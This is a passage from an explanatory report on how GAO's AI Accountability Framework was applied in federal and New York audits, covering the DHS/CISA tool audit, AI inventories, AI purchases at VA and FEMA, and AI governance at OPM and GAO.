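People also have blind spots. In an experiment by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Joseph Brazel and Justin Leiby, auditors were less likely to follow up on red flags from data tests they had played no part in developing, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Shipman (2025) of North Carolina State University gives the researchers' explanation that auditors feel less ownership of tests that others developed.

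This finding supports Ariga's doubts about human review, since most people who review AI output did not build the AI. It also counts against his suggestion that AI could list the fraud risks and leave the audit plan to people. Auditors who inherit a finished list may follow up on its warnings less thoroughly than on risks they thought of themselves. The researchers found a low-cost way to improve follow-up significantly, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

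### AI agents

AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own, make it harder to say where the review should happen. "Do the loops even exist?" Ariga asked on Pondering AI. He suggested mapping the whole workflow and deciding where oversight belongs. He thinks a person should probably check AI-written code before it goes live, and that lawmaking should stay slow and deliberative. Elsewhere he is happy for one AI to evaluate another's output.

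An auditor should be wary of using one AI to check another. "Trust but verify" depends on the checker being independent, and two systems built on the same model may well make the same mistakes. An agency that did this would need to test the checker separately, for example by planting known errors to see how many it catches. It would also need fuller records for an AI agent than for a chatbot. If an agent can look up a claimant's file, change it and stop a payment, a log of prompts and responses may not be enough to work out afterwards which step went wrong.

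## What happened when agencies and auditors acted on these ideas?

GAO first applied the Framework to another agency in an audit of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published in February 2024. Candice Wright, one of the GAO directors in charge of the audit, called it a "first attempt" in an interview with Federal News Network. The auditors planned to examine both of the AI systems that DHS listed for cybersecurity, but it was unclear whether one of them was AI. Staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs both systems for DHS, told GAO in July 2023 that they had not built that system as AI. DHS's technology office said that the system met the broad definition in a 2020 executive order, but acknowledged that the office didn't check whether the systems on its list were AI. CISA staff didn't understand how to get a system removed from the list, and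 the disputed system was still on it in November 2023.

The other system searches cyber threat reports for personal information, such as names and Social Security numbers. Companies and government bodies send these reports to CISA, which shares them widely. When the system flags a report, an analyst removes any personal information unrelated to the threat.

GAO tested this tool against 11 of the Framework's 31 key practices, choosing ones from all four principles that suited the tool and an early stage of AI adoption. CISA fully met four of them: involving stakeholders, documenting technical specifications, complying with the law, and setting procedures for human supervision. It fell short on the other seven:

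| Key practice | GAO's grade | What was missing | What CISA produced later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly met | Measures of speed, one of the tool's main goals | Metrics that include the time from detection to sharing |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially met | Written roles for this tool, including for other offices such as Privacy | A document defining the roles |
| Data sources | Not met | Any record of the data used to build the tool | A document on the data that outside partners send in |
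| Data reliability | Not met | Any assessment of that data | A report covering false detections and processing times |
| Component documentation | Mostly met | Proof that CISA had tuned the settings | Written procedures for tuning |
| System documentation | Minimally met | Test methods from before launch, limitations, corrective actions | Written test procedures |
| Monitoring plan | Partially met | Procedures and a schedule for this tool | A plan with manual and automatic tests |

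The worst gap was in the data records. CISA officials said the developers may have used made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers. But those developers had left, and CISA keeps records for only three years, so the officials no longer had the data. They didn't know of any check on its reliability, yet they told GAO that the data had been adequate. Ariga says an agency shouldn't be able to give that kind of assurance without evidence.

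CISA gave the auditors five test reports and seven tickets documenting changes, but most of the testing was for the larger information-sharing system. Only two reports concerned the tool. One covered the human review step, and the other described tests that CISA ran after the current version was in use.

A senior DHS technology official replied that the department had followed its existing processes, which didn't require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. GAO answered that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022 and that DHS's own 2020 AI strategy called for continual validation.

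### What DHS fixed

GAO made eight recommendations, one about the list of AI systems and seven about the tool. It couldn't force DHS to act, but DHS agreed to all eight, and GAO has since closed every one as implemented. DHS did the work between September 2024 and January 2025, finishing less than a year after the report. This is the clearest result that can be traced to the Framework, because the auditors used specific key practices from it to find gaps, and DHS responded to each one. CISA's analysts now have a dashboard to check monthly, and a named person in each part of DHS is responsible for the accuracy of the list of AI systems.

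A closed recommendation can still leave part of the problem unsolved. GAO had asked CISA to document the data used to develop the tool. As GAO describes it, CISA's new document covers the threat reports the tool now processes from outside partners. That is useful, but it doesn't identify the data the developers used years earlier.

The audit also provides little evidence of how well the tool protects privacy. CISA had found that people couldn't check all the flagged reports, so it changed the rules to send analysts only those with more than one type of personal information. GAO still gave CISA full marks for human supervision because the agency had considered how much review was appropriate and written procedures for it. None of the 11 grades measured how much personal information got through, so the paperwork objection has some force here. CISA now says it regularly tests the tool on sample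 names and numbers in various formats, which could reveal what the tool misses.

Audits like this are also slow. GAO worked on this one from September 2022 to February 2024 and assessed only one tool. By November 2023, DHS's list of AI uses had grown from 21 to 50.

### New York and the DHS inspector general

In his January 2024 testimony for GAO, Ariga said he had worked with New York State's auditors as they implemented the Framework. He didn't name an audit, but the most likely candidate is an audit of New York City's AI that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published in February 2023. It found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework," according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

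DiNapoli's office published a follow-up review on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city's technology office had partially implemented all three of the original recommendations. It had not yet finished setting requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, or arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State (2026) noted that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. The city has made less progress in three and a half years than CISA made in one, though writing rules for a whole city is a much bigger job than documenting one tool.

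Two other audits reached similar conclusions. In April 2025, DiNapoli found that New York State agencies had too little guidance on using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for steps such as appointing a chief AI officer but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Both audits support the Framework's position that agencies need clear rules and someone in charge. But auditors could reach that conclusion without the Framework, so the similarity doesn't show that either office used it.

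### Are agencies following the law?

GAO's government-wide review of December 2023 tested compliance with federal requirements, so its 35 recommendations don't depend on the Framework. The review is easy to confuse with the DHS audit, which came out two months later and also found faulty lists of AI systems.

GAO reviewed 23 agencies and found that 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information on every use. Ten of the 23 had met all the requirements that applied to them individually.

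Agencies have been slower to act on this review than DHS was to act on its audit. The first 23 recommendations on GAO's list cover 12 of the 19 agencies, and by August 2024 GAO had closed only three. Two of them were for OPM, where Ariga went to work that year. As of July 2024, OPM had still not given GAO a plan to make each of its AI applications comply with the 2020 executive order or retire it.

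Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told a House subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had still not corrected its AI inventory, almost two years after GAO asked it to. VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024, so correcting the inventory had become a much bigger job.

### What missing records cost

An agency that keeps poor records can also repeat its own mistakes. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors looked closely at 13 AI purchases by four agencies. Two of those purchases show how agencies lose what they learn.

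VA bought the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts and alert crisis responders. Officials retired it in January 2023, before it went into production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That was a sensible decision, and the kind Ariga wants agencies to be willing to make. But nobody documented the lessons. VA has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide, and an account of where SoKat fell short could have helped the teams behind them.

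The second case was at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is also part of DHS. FEMA used a vendor's model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images after disasters. Staff noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document what they had said, and FEMA then kept the vendor on for another 12 months. FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model after a disaster without knowing about either weakness. DHS officials said in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool.

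FEMA had also failed to obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the model's results with federal and state partners. This supports the Framework's advice to settle data access before buying.

GAO doesn't put a dollar figure on any of these losses or show that a veteran or disaster victim came to harm, but it does explain why the records were missing. Officials at all four agencies said they hadn't systematically recorded lessons because no policy required them to. The DHS official had given much the same reason for the missing test records. Some programs learned anyway. Officials at Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess, realized that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to account and wrote stricter requirements into later ones.

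GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and share them across government. The agencies agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in April 2026. GAO had judged the agencies against White House purchasing guidance, not the Framework, though its findings support the Framework's emphasis on records.

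### Ariga's own decisions

What is known about how Ariga managed AI at OPM comes mainly from his own account on Pondering AI, which no audit has confirmed.

When Ariga arrived at OPM, he knew that staff were using public services such as ChatGPT, but he didn't know how many. He took an auditor's approach, working with the IT department to scan the agency's network traffic, and found 55 AI services. Asking staff would probably have produced a shorter list. He then blocked all 55, which he said "did not make a lot of friends for me." He reasoned that OPM could do nothing about sensitive information once it had left the agency, and that OPM would bear the consequences regardless of the vendor's contract. The agency quickly set up an internal chatbot so that staff could experiment with that instead.

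According to Harris, VA chose a narrower rule that prohibits staff from using public AI services with sensitive data. The rule allows harmless uses but relies on every employee to judge what is sensitive. OPM's block was safer on the agency's own network but couldn't cover personal phones. Ariga said people had quietly shown him the AI they were using on their phones, which he called "speakeasy" use. An internal chatbot gives people less reason to use their phones this way, but he didn't say how many OPM staff switched to it.

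Ariga also changed how OPM made decisions about AI. He described the usual arrangement as a monthly one-hour meeting on every risk facing the agency, at which AI would get five minutes at best. OPM set up a smaller group that met every two weeks. It could tell a project's owners to make changes, or stop the project if they hadn't done certain evaluations. Ariga thinks such a group should include lawyers and purchasing staff as well as technologists, and a union representative if a system affects employees' jobs.

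This gave OPM a point before launch at which missing tests could hold up a system, which CISA had lacked. But the group was part of OPM's own management, so it wasn't the independent check that Ariga had called for at GAO. He gave no figures for how many projects the group stopped or changed. His decisions fit the Framework well, which he helped write, but he didn't say that OPM had used it to make them.

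Ariga's account is also the only source for the GAO study that found the agency could scale just one software product. He didn't give the study's date or explain its method, saying only that the limit reflected GAO's size and the complexity of its work. In January 2024, GAO's Innovation Lab had eight AI projects: three late-stage prototypes, three early prototypes and two concepts. If the limit applied then, GAO could have scaled at most one of them.

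### The position in 2026

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, includes a plan for choosing among such projects. The strategy has five pillars: governance, mission-driven use, data and infrastructure, workforce, and continuous monitoring. GAO names the Framework as one of the strategy's sources, along with the Green Book and others.

Under the monitoring pillar, GAO will track the costs, performance and results of its AI, and its leaders will consider suspending or ending anything that misses set thresholds. This resembles the monitoring cycle that Ariga describes, but GAO still has to develop the thresholds and a way to track costs and benefits. It rates itself as "developing" on four of the pillars and "foundational", the lowest level, on data. It hasn't yet created its framework for documenting where its AI systems' data come from, a practice for which CISA got no credit in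 2024. GAO is open about these gaps, and it plans to have measures of progress for every pillar before it updates the strategy in 2027.

For other agencies, the main rules are two memos that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. One covers the use of AI and requires each agency to have a generative AI policy with safeguards and oversight. It also requires extra testing and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety.

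The other memo covers purchasing. According to GAO, it calls for agencies to test AI before they award a contract and to be able to monitor it regularly afterward. For independent evaluations, agencies should use test data that the vendor can't see and that resemble what the system will process in practice. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their own policies to comply. They must still publish inventories of their AI uses, which the 2020 executive order first required and Congress put into law in 2022.

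These rules have a lot in common with the Framework, but that doesn't show that GAO's work shaped the memos, because testing and monitoring were standard advice by 2025 and NIST recommends them too. The memos also leave most of the testing to the agency that wants the system, so an outside check still depends largely on whether an auditor chooses to look.
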